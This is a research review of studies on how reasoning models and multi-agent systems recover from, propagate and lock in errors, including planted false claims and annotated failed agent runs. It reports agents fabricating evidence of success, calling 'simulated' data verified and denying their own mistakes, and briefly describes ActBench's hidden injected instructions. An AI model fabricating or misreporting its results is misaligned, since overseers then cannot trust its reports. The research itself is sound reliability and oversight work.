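A reasoning model can ignore its answers from earlier turns, but a false step in its current reasoning stays in the context until that reasoning ends. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test whether models can recover from such a step, and their results seem to conflict.

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) report the most encouraging result. They disrupted the reasoning of nine open models on 600 competition mathematics problems, plus others in science and logic, at five points between 10% and 90% of the way through. The disruptions included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact and a string of random characters. Each model then continued its own disrupted reasoning eight times. In most cases, the majority of the eight attempts still reached the right answer, and larger models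 recovered more reliably than smaller ones.

Recovery was less reliable when the disruption came early, probably because the model had written little correct work that could contradict it. Some disruptions also more than tripled the length of the reasoning. Expressions of doubt such as "wait" seemed to help the model recover. Having another model reword the reasoning removed many of these expressions and lowered accuracy, even though the content was supposed to stay the same.

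However, von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had already solved, and the mistakes were not the models' own. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examines 484 wrong answers that four models produced without interference. It classifies 89% of them as cases in which the model made a mistake early and then kept justifying it. The share was 80% for the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) similarly reports that when a model with only brief training failed, its early errors usually lasted to the end of its reasoning. Neither result shows how often models recover from early mistakes, because a model that recovers normally gets the answer right, and right answers are not in the sample.

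Replaying failed attempts from different points avoids this problem. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) studied failed attempts by Qwen3-4B, in thinking mode, at problems from the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The study cut each attempt at ten evenly spaced points, discarded everything after the cut and let the model continue 16 times. In the examples it shows, the model often succeeded from the early cuts, but beyond a certain point its success rate dropped sharply and stayed low. The model could therefore solve these problems, but something it wrote during the attempt made a solution unlikely. Deleting the text after that point restored much of its chance of success and kept the useful work it had already done.

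Other experiments support the idea that the bad text itself is the obstacle. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026), accuracy fell as models had to continue from longer misleading openings. Training models to continue from failed openings slowed this decline. It also made them benefit a little less from correct openings, presumably because a model that learns to rely less on its earlier work will sometimes do so when that work is right.

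Reasoning that doesn't share the bad start can also help. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a short, flawed opening lowered one 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy by about 20 percentage points. When parallel attempts at the same problem could share their reasoning, the loss shrank to about 8 points. Similarly, in the cascade model, a wrong cascade can break when people see new evidence.

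More second-guessing within a single attempt can accompany incorrect reasoning. *AbductionBench* (2026), a test of finding the best explanation for a set of observations, compares the correct and incorrect reasoning of eight models. The incorrect reasoning contained more unresolved contradictions from the first steps, and more backtracking and uncertainty around the middle. This doesn't show that backtracking does harm, because harder problems probably cause both more backtracking and more wrong answers.

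The advantage of reasoning models also depends on the task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) measures how often a response that contains a detected failure still ends in the right answer. On tasks where step-by-step calculation helps, reasoning models recovered two to three times as often as ordinary models. On some mixed tasks the two did about equally well, and on one logic test the ordinary models did better.

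Experiments that corrupt the middle of a model's reasoning but leave the final line alone could make the model look much better at recovering from errors than it is. The final line often states the answer, and *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) shows that small models tend to copy it. A model with 8 billion parameters was right only 35% of the time when correct reasoning ended with a wrong answer, but 99% of the time when wrong reasoning ended with the correct one.

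There is much less evidence about the most capable models. Companies that sell closed reasoning models generally don't let outsiders edit the model's reasoning, so experiments that cut or alter it mostly use open models. Researchers can still ask a closed model to review its work. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), frontier models solved problems under unfamiliar laws, such as force equals mass times velocity, and then assessed their own earlier steps. In 22 of the 30 trials in which a model had made a mistake, it reported that it had made none. The sample is small, but it suggests that capable models can also have trouble finding errors in their own work when nobody tells them where to look.

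Nearly all of these experiments on recovery use short, self-contained problems, whereas an agent usually works with a long context of tool results and earlier steps. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that long surrounding text makes reasoning models check their work less often and less effectively. Inserting a reminder to check everything again improved accuracy, and also removing the surrounding text improved it further. An agent partway through a long task may therefore be worse at recovering from its own mistakes than the same model is on a single mathematics problem.

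## Experiments on errors passed between agents and between tasks

### What a handoff leaves out

When a model makes a mistake in its reasoning, it usually still has the text that could expose the mistake in its context, but the next agent in a pipeline often doesn't have that text. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a single agent, which can consult its full history at every step, with a group of agents, which lose information because they have to compress what they know into messages.

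When an agent passes on a figure without the evidence for it, any doubt about the figure can be lost too. A single handoff can then turn a hedged figure into a stated fact, as citation can. In the market example, suppose the research agent had also found a bank's estimate of $5 billion and only leaned towards the website's $8 billion. If its message gives just the $8 billion, the next agent can't tell this figure from one in audited accounts.

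These experiments differ in how much the receiving agent gets, from a short message to the original question with every earlier answer attached. Errors seem to last longest when the agent has to build on earlier work instead of replacing it.

### When each agent rewrites the answer

*Hallucination Cascade* ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten topics including the Roman Empire and black holes. Each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote a new answer in which it could change anything. The study split every answer into separate claims and scored each from 0 to 1, using a list of verified facts and another model's judgement. A high score meant that a claim was poorly supported.

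The average score fell from 0.413 to 0.345 in the two-agent chains and from 0.422 to 0.272 in the three-agent chains. The study also matched claims between consecutive answers to track them.

| What happened to the claim | First to second agent | Second to third agent |
|---|---|---|
| False claim corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| False claim weakened | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| False claim preserved | 24.7% | 17.9% |
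| False claim amplified | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Claim deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| True claim spoiled or needlessly removed | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| Claim transformed | 2.1% | 1.3% |

Agents corrected or weakened false claims much more often than they amplified them. But they also lost some true ones, and factual accuracy in the three-agent chains fell from 0.789 to 0.769. A single agent that could look up documents was more accurate, at 0.815, although its answers contained more poorly supported claims.

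The fall in the score may not be due to the handoffs. The averages for each model exactly match those for each position, which implies that GPT-5.3 always went first in these runs, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. Later answers could have been better supported because different models wrote them. A separate test of all six orders suggests that position also matters. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it went first, but 0.33 or 0.34 when it went last and could revise other models' answers. The final model mattered too, since the chains that ended with Llama scored 0.26 and 0.27.

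The study's design also includes planted false statements and chains of five and seven agents, but the paper reports no separate results for them. It therefore can't show how long a planted error survives or whether the improvement continues in longer chains.

Even if the repairs are real, these chains are an easy case. Each new answer replaces the last one, so an agent can drop a false claim without breaking anything.

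### When each fix builds on the last

Early errors are harder to recover from in code, because each later change has to work with the earlier ones. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) collects 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects and groups them into 100 series. Nearly every series has three bugs, and the fixes within a series touch overlapping code. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, worked through each series in order under two conditions. In one, the researchers reset the repository before each bug and applied the human developers' fixes for all the earlier ones. In the other, the agent continued from its own earlier fixes, whether or not they had worked.

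Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when the researchers reset the repository and 36.5% when they inherited their own work. The difference of 22 percentage points is the effect of leaving earlier mistakes in place. All of it arises after the first bug, because agents have no earlier work to inherit on the first. In the simplest setup, which kept the agent's full working history on each bug in its context, agents fixed the first bug 58.6% of the time with resets and 57.1% without. On the second bug, they succeeded 64.3% of the time with resets and 39.3% without. On the third, agents without resets succeeded 27.7% of the time, while agents with resets did better than they had on the first, so later bugs were evidently no harder when the earlier work had been done correctly.

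Jin and colleagues found that 318 of the 663 failures on second and third bugs in this setup (48%) involved a bug that the same model had fixed after a reset. This share rose from 43% at the second bug to 52% at the third. The researchers attribute these failures to the inherited code.

Agents' performance varies between runs, so a model might have fixed some of these bugs after a reset by luck. The overall failure rates are a check on this, because good and bad luck should roughly cancel out. The failure rate on the second bug was 60.7% without resets and 35.7% with them, a reduction of about 41%, which is close to the 43% from comparing individual bugs. Jin and colleagues had kept only series in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, could fix more than half of the bugs after resets. The reduction would probably be smaller in a harder set of bugs, where agents would fail more often for other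 reasons.

When the researchers could trace an inherited failure to one shared file, the agent's earlier fix had changed too little about nine times as often as it had changed too much. In a series from the medical imaging library MONAI, the developers' fix for an early bug covered five files, but the agent edited only the two named in the bug report. It later made the right change for another bug, but a test still failed because the other three files lacked the earlier fix. In a series from the hardware design tool Amaranth, the agent changed too much, rewriting three unrelated files. The next bug involved two of them, and all eight tests for that bug failed.

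The agent could not have avoided some of these omissions. Someone who read only the first MONAI report might also have changed two files. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some tests require things that no earlier bug report mentioned, but they think this explains only a small portion of the failures. The portion could be larger, since most of the failures they could trace involved missing work.

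Agents did barely better when they kept their conversation from one bug to the next, with average success of 36.9%, compared with 36.5% when they started a new conversation. GPT-5.5 was the exception, improving from 42.2% to 46.8%. A conversation records what an agent did, but it may not show which files the agent should also have changed.

Inheriting earlier work reduced agents' success more when their context was compressed. It lowered success by 33% in relative terms when agents kept the full text of their work on the current bug, by 40% when they summarised it, and by 41% when sub-agents read and edited the files for them. An agent that sees less of the code may be less likely to notice errors in it.

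In about 40% of the failures that Jin and colleagues attributed to inherited code, the agent's new fix broke something that had previously worked. In another 34%, the agent produced no usable fix. The earlier error was entrenched in these cases because nobody could fix the latest bug properly without first redoing the earlier work.

### Predicting how far an error will travel

Unlike a series of bug fixes, a team of agents can be arranged so that the same error reaches an agent by several routes. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether measurements of individual agents can predict how an error will affect the whole system. Its method is called REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents).

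REPA starts with two runs on the same question, one of which contains a planted error. A scoring model compares the two versions of each agent's input and of its output. It rates from 0 to 1 how much they differ in four respects: factual errors, hallucination, faithfulness to the source, and relevance to the task. REPA then estimates two things for each agent:

- **Input assembly** is how much a change in the source text or in earlier agents' messages changes what the agent receives.
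- **Processing** is how much a change in what the agent receives changes what it writes.

The distinction is useful because the two causes may need different fixes. An agent might repeat an error because the workflow showed it the same false claim three times, in which case changing who reads which messages could help. It might also accept a claim it has seen only once, and then changing its instructions could help.

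In symbols, if *f* lists the changes in the source and in the earlier messages, then

*x*ᵢₙ = *A f* and *x*ₒᵤₜ = *M x*ᵢₙ,

where the matrix *A* describes input assembly and *M* describes processing. They are matrices because one kind of change can lead to another, as when a factual error in the input makes the output less relevant.

An example with single numbers shows how these effects combine. Suppose three agents work in a line, each passing on 80% of any change in its input, and 90% of the change in each message reaches the next agent's input. A planted change of size 1 becomes 0.8 in the first agent's output, 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.58 in the second's, and 0.41 in the third's. If the third agent also reads the first agent's message, and half of the change in that message reaches its input, its output changes by 0.73 instead. The extra connection nearly doubles the effect, even though each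 agent still passes on 80% of any change in its input. REPA adds up the contributions of all such routes, much as one might count citation paths but give less weight to those along which a claim fades.

For broader testing, Yu and colleagues built ErrPropBench-10, a set of 1,500 questions. It covers seven subjects, such as photosynthesis and blockchain, and includes questions from three existing collections that require facts from several documents. A model planted each error by making a small, fluent edit to a text, such as changing a name, date or quantity. The altered text went either to every agent that read the shared input or to only one agent. The main experiments used HotpotQA, one of the existing collections, with three Qwen models and six workflows: a sequence, parallel voting, debate, a hierarchy, rounds of feedback, and a mesh in which agents exchange messages widely.

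REPA fitted its estimates on one set of questions, then predicted which combinations of error, placement and workflow would change the final output most on a second set. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects averaged 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. A regression that predicted the final change directly from the planted change, ignoring the steps between, averaged 0.47. In the wider test on all ten subjects and collections, REPA's correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81.

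REPA is much better at ranking effects than at predicting their size. Its average error in size was 0.23, hardly better than the regression's 0.25. The comparison of rankings may also overstate REPA's advantage, because REPA used information about whether an error had gone to every agent or only one, whereas the regression pooled both cases. A regression with that information would show more clearly how much the intermediate steps add. The scoring model also received details of the planted error, which could have influenced its ratings despite instructions to ignore them.

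Yu and colleagues also used such estimates to choose which agent to repair. They disabled one or two agents in a workflow by making them return a placeholder, then restored the original instructions of one agent chosen by each method. REPA selected the agent whose work had declined most after subtracting the decline its inputs could explain. The subtraction matters because the agent whose output changes most may only be passing on another agent's failure. REPA's repairs raised accuracy from about 17% to 31%, close to the undamaged system's 32%. In a related test with one failed agent, REPA identified it 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a method that chose the agent with the largest change.

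However, a missing answer is much easier to recognise than a plausible false one, and the method needed a fault-free run of the same question for comparison, which someone investigating an ordinary failure wouldn't have. Yu and colleagues also used REPA in a way that doesn't require a known fault. They retrieved documents relevant to each question and gave them only to one agent, selected using REPA. This raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over no retrieval and used 16% more tokens. It cost 55 to 60% as much as giving the documents to every agent, with similar accuracy on two of the three models and lower accuracy on the third.

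### Which workflows spread errors

In Yu and colleagues' experiments, an error in the shared input lowered average accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. An error given to one agent lowered it by only 2 to 4 points. When the shared input is wrong, no agent has a correct copy to use in challenging the others.

The effect of an error also depended on the workflow. With the 14-billion-parameter model, an error in the shared input cut the mesh's accuracy from 38% to 8%, while the feedback workflow's accuracy fell only from 34% to 28%. The mesh's many connections give an error more ways to reach each agent, and messages that all derive from one false document can look like independent support.

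Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tracked how one false statement spread in six popular software frameworks for agent teams. They added a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source to one agent's instructions, then checked which agents repeated or relied on it. In five frameworks, every agent eventually did, even in teams with a designated reviewer. The notice spread one agent at a time in chains, but in frameworks with a central agent it reached all the others as soon as the central agent accepted it.

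Their mathematical model treats this like an infection. Let β be the chance that a message containing the false claim persuades the agent that reads it, and let δ be the chance that an agent which has accepted the claim drops it in the next round. If every agent reads messages from *k* others, the claim initially spreads when

β*k* > δ.

The fitted values of δ were between 0 and 2.5%, so agents almost never dropped the notice once they had accepted it. With δ that low, even a small β is enough to meet the condition. But the condition applies to groups in which messages can circulate. In a one-way pipeline they don't circulate, though an error can still reach every later agent once.

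The false notice may have had much of its effect because it was in an agent's instructions, which models learn to follow. The agents may also have had no way to find out that it was outdated. In a later experiment, Xie and colleagues inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message. In most combinations of framework and task, the claim reached the final result in fewer than 12% of runs, but in one it did so in 47%.

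In the two frameworks with a central agent, the notice spread to every agent when it started with the central one. When it started with a worker, only 10% of agents took it up in one framework and 16% in the other. A central agent can stop a worker's error from reaching the other workers, but there may be no agent to stop the central agent's own errors. A team that can check only one agent's claims against the sources should probably check the central agent's.

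Xie and colleagues also introduced a correction at different times. On average, the error had affected one round of messages by the second step, 2.9 rounds by the fourth and 3.9 by the sixth. The count rises simply because more messages have passed, so it shows how much a late correction has to undo, not whether the agents would reject it, although Xie and colleagues describe the rise as growing resistance to correction.

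Kim and colleagues compared teams with and without a coordinator on a larger scale, testing 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They gave single agents and teams equal computing budgets. Relative to a single agent, they reported "error amplification" of 17.2 times for agents working independently, 7.8 for agents debating as equals, 5.1 for a mixture of coordination and debate, and 4.4 for agents under a central coordinator.

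These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in each run, so they do not mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Failure rates on the tasks differed much less, at 53.4% for single agents, 63.0% for independent teams and 53.7% for centrally coordinated teams. The amplification figure also had no significant effect of its own on performance once Kim and colleagues accounted for the other features of each team. The independent agents never communicated, so they did not pass errors to one another. The software joined their answers without comparing them, so their higher failure rate shows the effect of not checking.

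No structure was best for every task. A central coordinator improved scores by 81% on financial analysis, where agents could study filings, news and operations separately. It lowered them by 50% on planning tasks in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before and dividing the work mostly added messages.

### Planted errors and model size

Planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than natural ones. A changed date in one document may contradict another document, so a careful agent could catch it. But a fluent edit shows none of the hesitation that might accompany a model's own guess. In teams built on one model, natural errors can be harder to catch because the reviewer may share the weakness that produced them. None of these experiments compares planted and natural errors in the same workflow. Jin and colleagues studied errors the agents made themselves, so their study is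 better evidence of what happens in practice, although it covers only Python code and short series of bugs.

Many tests also use small models, and it isn't clear which way this biases the results. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that safety depends on how agents interact, reports that large models reach almost total agreement and rarely correct one another, while small models remain more independent. It suggests that a more capable model justifies its mistakes more persuasively. Yu and colleagues' largest model, with 122 billion parameters, was the most accurate in every workflow before they planted errors, but its accuracy still fell by 21 to 33 percentage points when the error was in the shared input. Model size made little difference within one model family in Jin and colleagues' simplest setup. Inheriting earlier work lowered success by 29% for GPT-5.5, 32% for GPT-5.4-mini and 30%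 for GPT-5.4-nano.

Reasoning before answering removed self-conditioning in the running-sum task, but it did not stop inherited code from lowering performance. Jin and colleagues ran the models that could reason at medium reasoning effort, and all seven models still did worse without resets.

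## Where errors enter and lock in: studies of recorded agent runs

Researchers who plant an error know where it started, but they learn little about the errors agents make unprompted. To study those, they collect recordings of failed runs, read each one in full and mark where it went wrong. In two detailed studies from 2026, the error behind a failure usually came early, and the run often contained information that could have corrected it. Other researchers object that reading a transcript can't establish what caused a failure.

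### From the decisive error to lock-in

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao and colleagues studied agents that work by typing commands into a terminal. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench, which counts a run as successful only if the final state of the machine passes its tests. Seven models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each ran in three *scaffolds* (software that connects a model to its tools). After discarding incomplete runs, the researchers had 610 successful and 1,184 failed runs on 89 tasks.

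In each failed run they marked three steps, counting one turn of reasoning and action as a step:

- The *decisive error* is the error that determined the failure. The agent may have made and repaired other errors before it.
- *Lock-in* is the step after which the researchers saw no successful correction.
- The *first visible sign* is the first output that reveals a problem, such as an error message. It can come before or after lock-in.

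Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and cited evidence for them. Two people then read the whole run and decided every label. Their independent judgments agreed closely.

The median decisive error came at step 7, the median lock-in at step 12 and the median first visible sign at step 16. The median recovery window, the number of steps from a run's decisive error to its lock-in, was only one step. This can differ from the five steps between the median error and the median lock-in because the window is measured within each run before the median is taken. For example, if three runs make their decisive errors at steps 1, 7 and 12 and lock in at steps 12, 8 and 13 respectively, the median error is at step 7 and the median lock-in at step 12, but the windows are 11, 1 and 1 steps, with a median of 1.

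The number of steps available for recovery varied widely among failed runs, so a one-step window is not typical. In 39% of these runs, the error locked in immediately. Another 17% had one or two steps in which to recover, and 44% had three or more, including 20% that had more than ten.

First errors tend to come early even when every step is equally risky, so an early median doesn't show that early steps are especially risky. Zhao and colleagues also note that the decisive error typically falls in the first quarter of a failed run, but its relative position depends on how long the agent continues afterwards. An error at step 7 falls halfway through a run that ends at step 14, but only about a quarter of the way through one that ends at step 27, the median length of the failed runs.

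Most agents kept working after lock-in, and only 18% of failed runs ended soon after it. In 24% of failed runs, the agent spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong problem, typically for another 21 steps. In 28%, it mostly ran checks that could no longer change the outcome. Agents also fabricated evidence of success in 26% of failed runs, and 84% of this fabrication began at or after lock-in. In a pipeline, fabricated evidence could carry the error into the next agent's work.

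### A command that failed silently

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a Git repository. At step 2, it entered a command to find the repository and `cd` into it. The command printed nothing, as `cd` normally does when it works, so the agent assumed it was now in the repository, but it was still in its starting folder.

The command may have run without an error, because if the search found no repository, the rest of the command would have moved to the folder it was already in. Printing the current folder's name at step 3 would have exposed the mistake.

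At step 6, the agent tried to set up a Git branch and again saw no output. Zhao and colleagues place lock-in at this step. From step 7 to step 22, the agent wrote the website's pages in the wrong folder without any error appearing. At step 23, it tried to add the pages to the repository, and Git returned an error because the folder was not a repository.

Lock-in means only that nobody saw the agent recover. Even then, the agent could probably have found the repository and moved the finished pages into it without rewriting them. So this error determined the outcome of the run, but it may not have been deeply entrenched.

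### Why agents made these errors

False premises, in which an agent acts on an assumption it hasn't checked, caused 30.7% of the decisive errors. Gaps in the agent's knowledge caused 24.0%, and ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement caused 14.9%. Zhao and colleagues classify 57.9% of decisive errors as *epistemic*, meaning the agent could have avoided them with information already available. This share ranged from 44% to 80% across the 21 combinations of model and scaffold.

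A false premise can also undermine the check that should expose it. When asked to create a shared folder in a particular place, Gemini 2.5 Pro tried a command with `sudo`, a program that grants administrator rights. The command failed with the error "sudo: not found", meaning the program wasn't installed. Gemini misread this as a lack of permission and eventually created the folder somewhere else. It then checked the new folder's permissions and found them correct.

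It is not always clear whether an error came from misused information or missing knowledge. Gemini had the relevant message, but it may have misread it or not known what it meant. The annotators agreed well on the causes, so they applied the categories consistently, but their agreement doesn't show how many of these errors better checking would have prevented.

### Recovery and warning signs

In 71% of successful runs, agents recovered from at least one error. That is about 433 runs. All 1,184 failed runs also contained an error, so roughly 27% of the runs with any error still succeeded.

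Zhao and colleagues found visible warning signs about equally often in successful (74%) and failed (72%) runs. Agents responded to at least one sign in 92% of successful runs, but only 37% of failed runs included a response before lock-in. They conclude that recovery depends less on whether a sign appears than on whether the agent acts on it.

That may be true, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. A successful run has no lock-in, so the agent has the whole run to respond. In a failed run, only responses before lock-in count, and the first sign often appears after it. In the website run, for example, the clear warning came 17 steps after lock-in. A fairer comparison would count only warnings that appeared while the agent could still recover.

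Another model had trouble spotting these failures as they happened. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening steps of 600 runs, without the outcomes, and asked whether each run had already locked in. Its "yes" answers were correct 82% of the time, but it identified at most 28.8% of the locked-in runs and flagged fewer than one in ten failures before lock-in.

When given only a task's name, the model identified 3% of the locked-in runs in which the agent had neglected a requirement. This rose to 22% when the model was given the main requirements. Someone who doesn't know that the website belongs in a repository has little reason to object when an agent builds it elsewhere.

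### When decisive errors come later

In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied agents that usually gather information first, unlike terminal agents, which often start changing things within a few steps. They found that many of the decisive errors came in the middle of the run or later. The researchers labelled 400 failed runs of customer-service agents, which question a user before acting, and 86 failed runs of coding agents, which explore a repository before editing it. The coding runs averaged about 120 steps. Three people annotated each run, and the study used a label only if at least two agreed.

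Where an error occurs in a run therefore depends partly on when the agent has to commit to a decision. An agent that spends its first 60 steps reading code can't choose the wrong fix at step 7, but it can already misread something that later leads to the wrong fix.

Qi and colleagues also counted smaller errors in 50 failed runs from two older collections. They found 381 errors, nearly eight per run. The agents later repaired 62% of the errors other than the decisive one in each run. Another 31% lasted to the end, and 7% stayed uncorrected but had no effect. In one harmless case, an agent miscounted four search results as two, but no later decision depended on the count.

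### Evidence that agents did not use

Wang and colleagues, in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, 88 of them from Who&When, a public collection of 184 failed runs by two systems answering research questions. One system, Magentic-One, has a lead agent that directs others to browse the web, read files and write code. The other, CaptainAgent, has a manager that assembles a team of experts for each question. The collection includes human labels for the responsible agent and the decisive step. Both systems used GPT-4o, according to *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), so these runs are dated evidence about what agents can do.

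Claude, a language model, annotated the runs. A separate instance read each run in full and filled in a form with 38 fields, such as where the error entered and whether anything in the run contradicted it. Wang and colleagues could not report how well these labels agree with a person's labels on the same form.

In the Who&When runs, the error entered a median of 18% of the way through. The step Claude identified as the error's origin matched the human label for the decisive step in 40 of the 88 runs, came earlier in 37 and later in 11. Some difference is expected, because Claude looked for the earliest error that led to the failure, while the human labels mark the step whose correction would have prevented it. When Claude chose an earlier step, the team's plan or list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption, and an agent acted on it at the labelled step.

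Wrong decisions made with adequate information accounted for 42% of the errors. Another 26% were fabrications, in which an agent asserted something it had not observed or gave a tool a made-up input. One agent passed a tool the text "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" instead of a real access key, and the tool reported success.

Of the 95 runs, 68 (72%) contained evidence against the error before the failure became apparent. In 32 of those, the evidence was there when the error entered. Agents acted on the evidence in seven runs and failed to act on it in 88% of the runs that contained it. In 41 runs, the evidence reached an agent that never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. In one such run, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that their distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

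Agents responded in 34 runs, for example by trying a different approach, but no response fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it. Typically, an agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. For example, an agent might notice that the team was repeating itself and write a new plan, but the team would soon start repeating itself again.

Wang and colleagues looked only at failed runs and recorded only errors whose consequences reached the failure, so an error that a response had removed completely would normally have been excluded. The lack of full corrections is therefore weak evidence about how well such responses usually work. Similarly, the 88% doesn't show how often agents use contrary evidence in general. The finding that 72% of the failures were not simply due to missing information is more informative, but Claude was looking for contradictions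 in runs already known to have failed, and these contradictions would have been harder to recognise at the time.

### Which controls could have reached the error

For each run, Claude also judged which kinds of control could have both detected and affected the error. It could select several but had to choose one as the most direct.

| Control | Could have reached the error (of 95 runs) | Most direct control |
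|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the evidence | 70 | 11 |
| Task requirements and limits fixed at the start | 64 | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the environment | 41 | 17 |
| Rules for stopping a stalled run | 38 | 14 |
| Provenance for stored facts | 36 | 20 |
| Human review | 31 | 0 |
| Rules on what agents may do during a run | 30 | 3 |
| Automated tests | 20 | 8 |
| Rules for coordination between agents | 18 | 4 |
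| Separating different flows of information | 4 | 1 |
| Checkpoint and restore | 1 | 0 |

Nobody reran the agents with these controls in place, so the counts are Claude's judgments about what might have helped. They are probably optimistic, because a judge can help only if it notices the relevant evidence and the agents accept its verdict. The agents in these runs often ignored evidence they already had. Provenance was most often the direct control, mainly because a rule against storing claims without a source would have rejected many of the fabrications.

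Checkpointing comes last in the table, yet Claude judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. The two figures measure different things. Although a saved copy can't detect an error, it can be enough to undo one if somebody already knows where the error began.

In another 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, and Wang and colleagues expect the agents would have repeated it after a restore. If a manager gave its team the wrong task, the team would still have the wrong task after a restore. But an agent that chose a bad plan might choose differently on a second attempt, as models did when researchers restarted failed mathematics solutions from an earlier point. The number of runs a restore could have saved may therefore be higher than 35.

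Some of the failures weren't due to the agents alone. Wang and colleagues searched the raw text of every run in Who&When and found that a content filter had crashed the lead agent in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the lead agent in 21 of those 25 runs. That agent may well have made a serious mistake earlier, but nobody knows whether the team would have recovered if the filter hadn't crashed the lead agent.

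### What makes an error decisive

Many studies define a decisive error *counterfactually*, by what would have happened without it. Let *R*(*t*) be the run that results from replacing step *t* with a correct step and leaving everything before it unchanged. The decisive error is at the smallest *t* for which *R*(*t*) succeeds.

The definition needs to specify what happens after the replacement. Qi and colleagues assume that the rest of the run is correct. Taken literally, this assumption makes an agent's first mistake decisive even if the agent later repaired it, because a run with no further mistakes will normally succeed. Their annotators avoid this problem by excluding repaired mistakes.

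The alternative is to let the same agent continue from the corrected step. Its success will vary between attempts, so an error can be more or less decisive. Correcting one step might raise the chance of success from 10% to 60%. Some failures may have no single decisive error. In 34 of their 95 runs, Wang and colleagues recorded a second, independent error that also carried through to the failure. If either error is enough to ruin a run, correcting one won't prevent the failure unless the agent also avoids the other.

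*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that failures often have several plausible causes, and that benchmarks which accept only one understate how well language models find them. A model that names a different plausible cause gets no credit.

Few studies test whether correcting a given step would have changed the outcome. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, define the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would reverse the failure. But their method has a language model estimate that step from the recorded run, without rerunning anything.

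Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object that reading a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely occurs alongside it. They cite MAST, a catalogue of agent failures, whose creators found that verification failures were frequent even in successful runs. Wang and colleagues found missing or incomplete verification in 44 of their failed runs, but without successful runs for comparison, we can't tell whether these gaps made failure more likely.

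Pakhomov and Nijkamp give an example from ActBench, a safety test in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads. Responses from online services carried the hidden instructions in 84.9% of the cases where an agent behaved unsafely. This is almost exactly the share one would expect if the location made no difference, because the test's designers had put the instructions in service responses in 84.6% of the labelled tasks. The figure by itself is therefore not evidence that agents trust service responses too readily. An adjusted comparison found no clear effect in either direction.

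The objection applies to the causal conclusions in both annotation studies, but their descriptions are still useful. A reader can tell from a transcript when a false belief first appears, which later steps repeat it and whether the agent saw evidence against it, but not whether the run would have succeeded without that belief.

### Replaying a run with one change

Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend replaying the run. A researcher restores the agent and its environment to a point partway through, changes one thing in the history the agent sees, and lets it continue. The researcher also runs the agent from the same point without the change, to see what it would have done anyway.

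Suppose the agent in the market example writes that the market is worth $8 billion, when the true figure is $5 billion, and eventually recommends entering it. To test whether the error affected the recommendation, a researcher could restore the run to the moment after the agent wrote the figure and continue it ten times with $8 billion and ten times with $5 billion. If the agent recommends entry nine times with the false figure and three times with the true one, the error mattered. If it recommends entry nine times with the false figure and eight times with the true one, it would probably have made the same recommendation without the error.

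Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe four kinds of change:

- correcting errors in the history;
- attributing the same text to a different source, as Chen and colleagues did when they relabelled false claims;
- replacing the history with harmless text of the same length;
- inserting an error, an outdated fact or a summary.

Researchers can separate the effect of a history's content from that of its length by replacing the history with different text of the same length. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which agents repeatedly chose whether to cooperate. One model cooperated 6.9% of the time with its original 80-round history. When the researchers replaced nearly all of that history with invented records of cooperation, the rate rose to 97.4%, so the history's length alone could not explain the low rate.

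Changing what an agent sees doesn't undo its earlier actions. In the website run, a researcher could edit the history to show that the agent was in the wrong folder, but any pages it had already written would remain. To measure the error's full effect, the researcher would have to restart before the error or correct both the history and the files. ChainSWE did something like the latter when it reset repositories between bugs.

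### Restoring a run exactly

A replay can be misleading if the restored run differs unnoticed from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a fixed script in place of a language model, so any difference had to come from the environment. The script performed tasks with tools that randomly failed 5% or 20% of the time. They saved snapshots at 24 points, checked that the restored copies were identical to the saved state, and compared what happened next with the original run.

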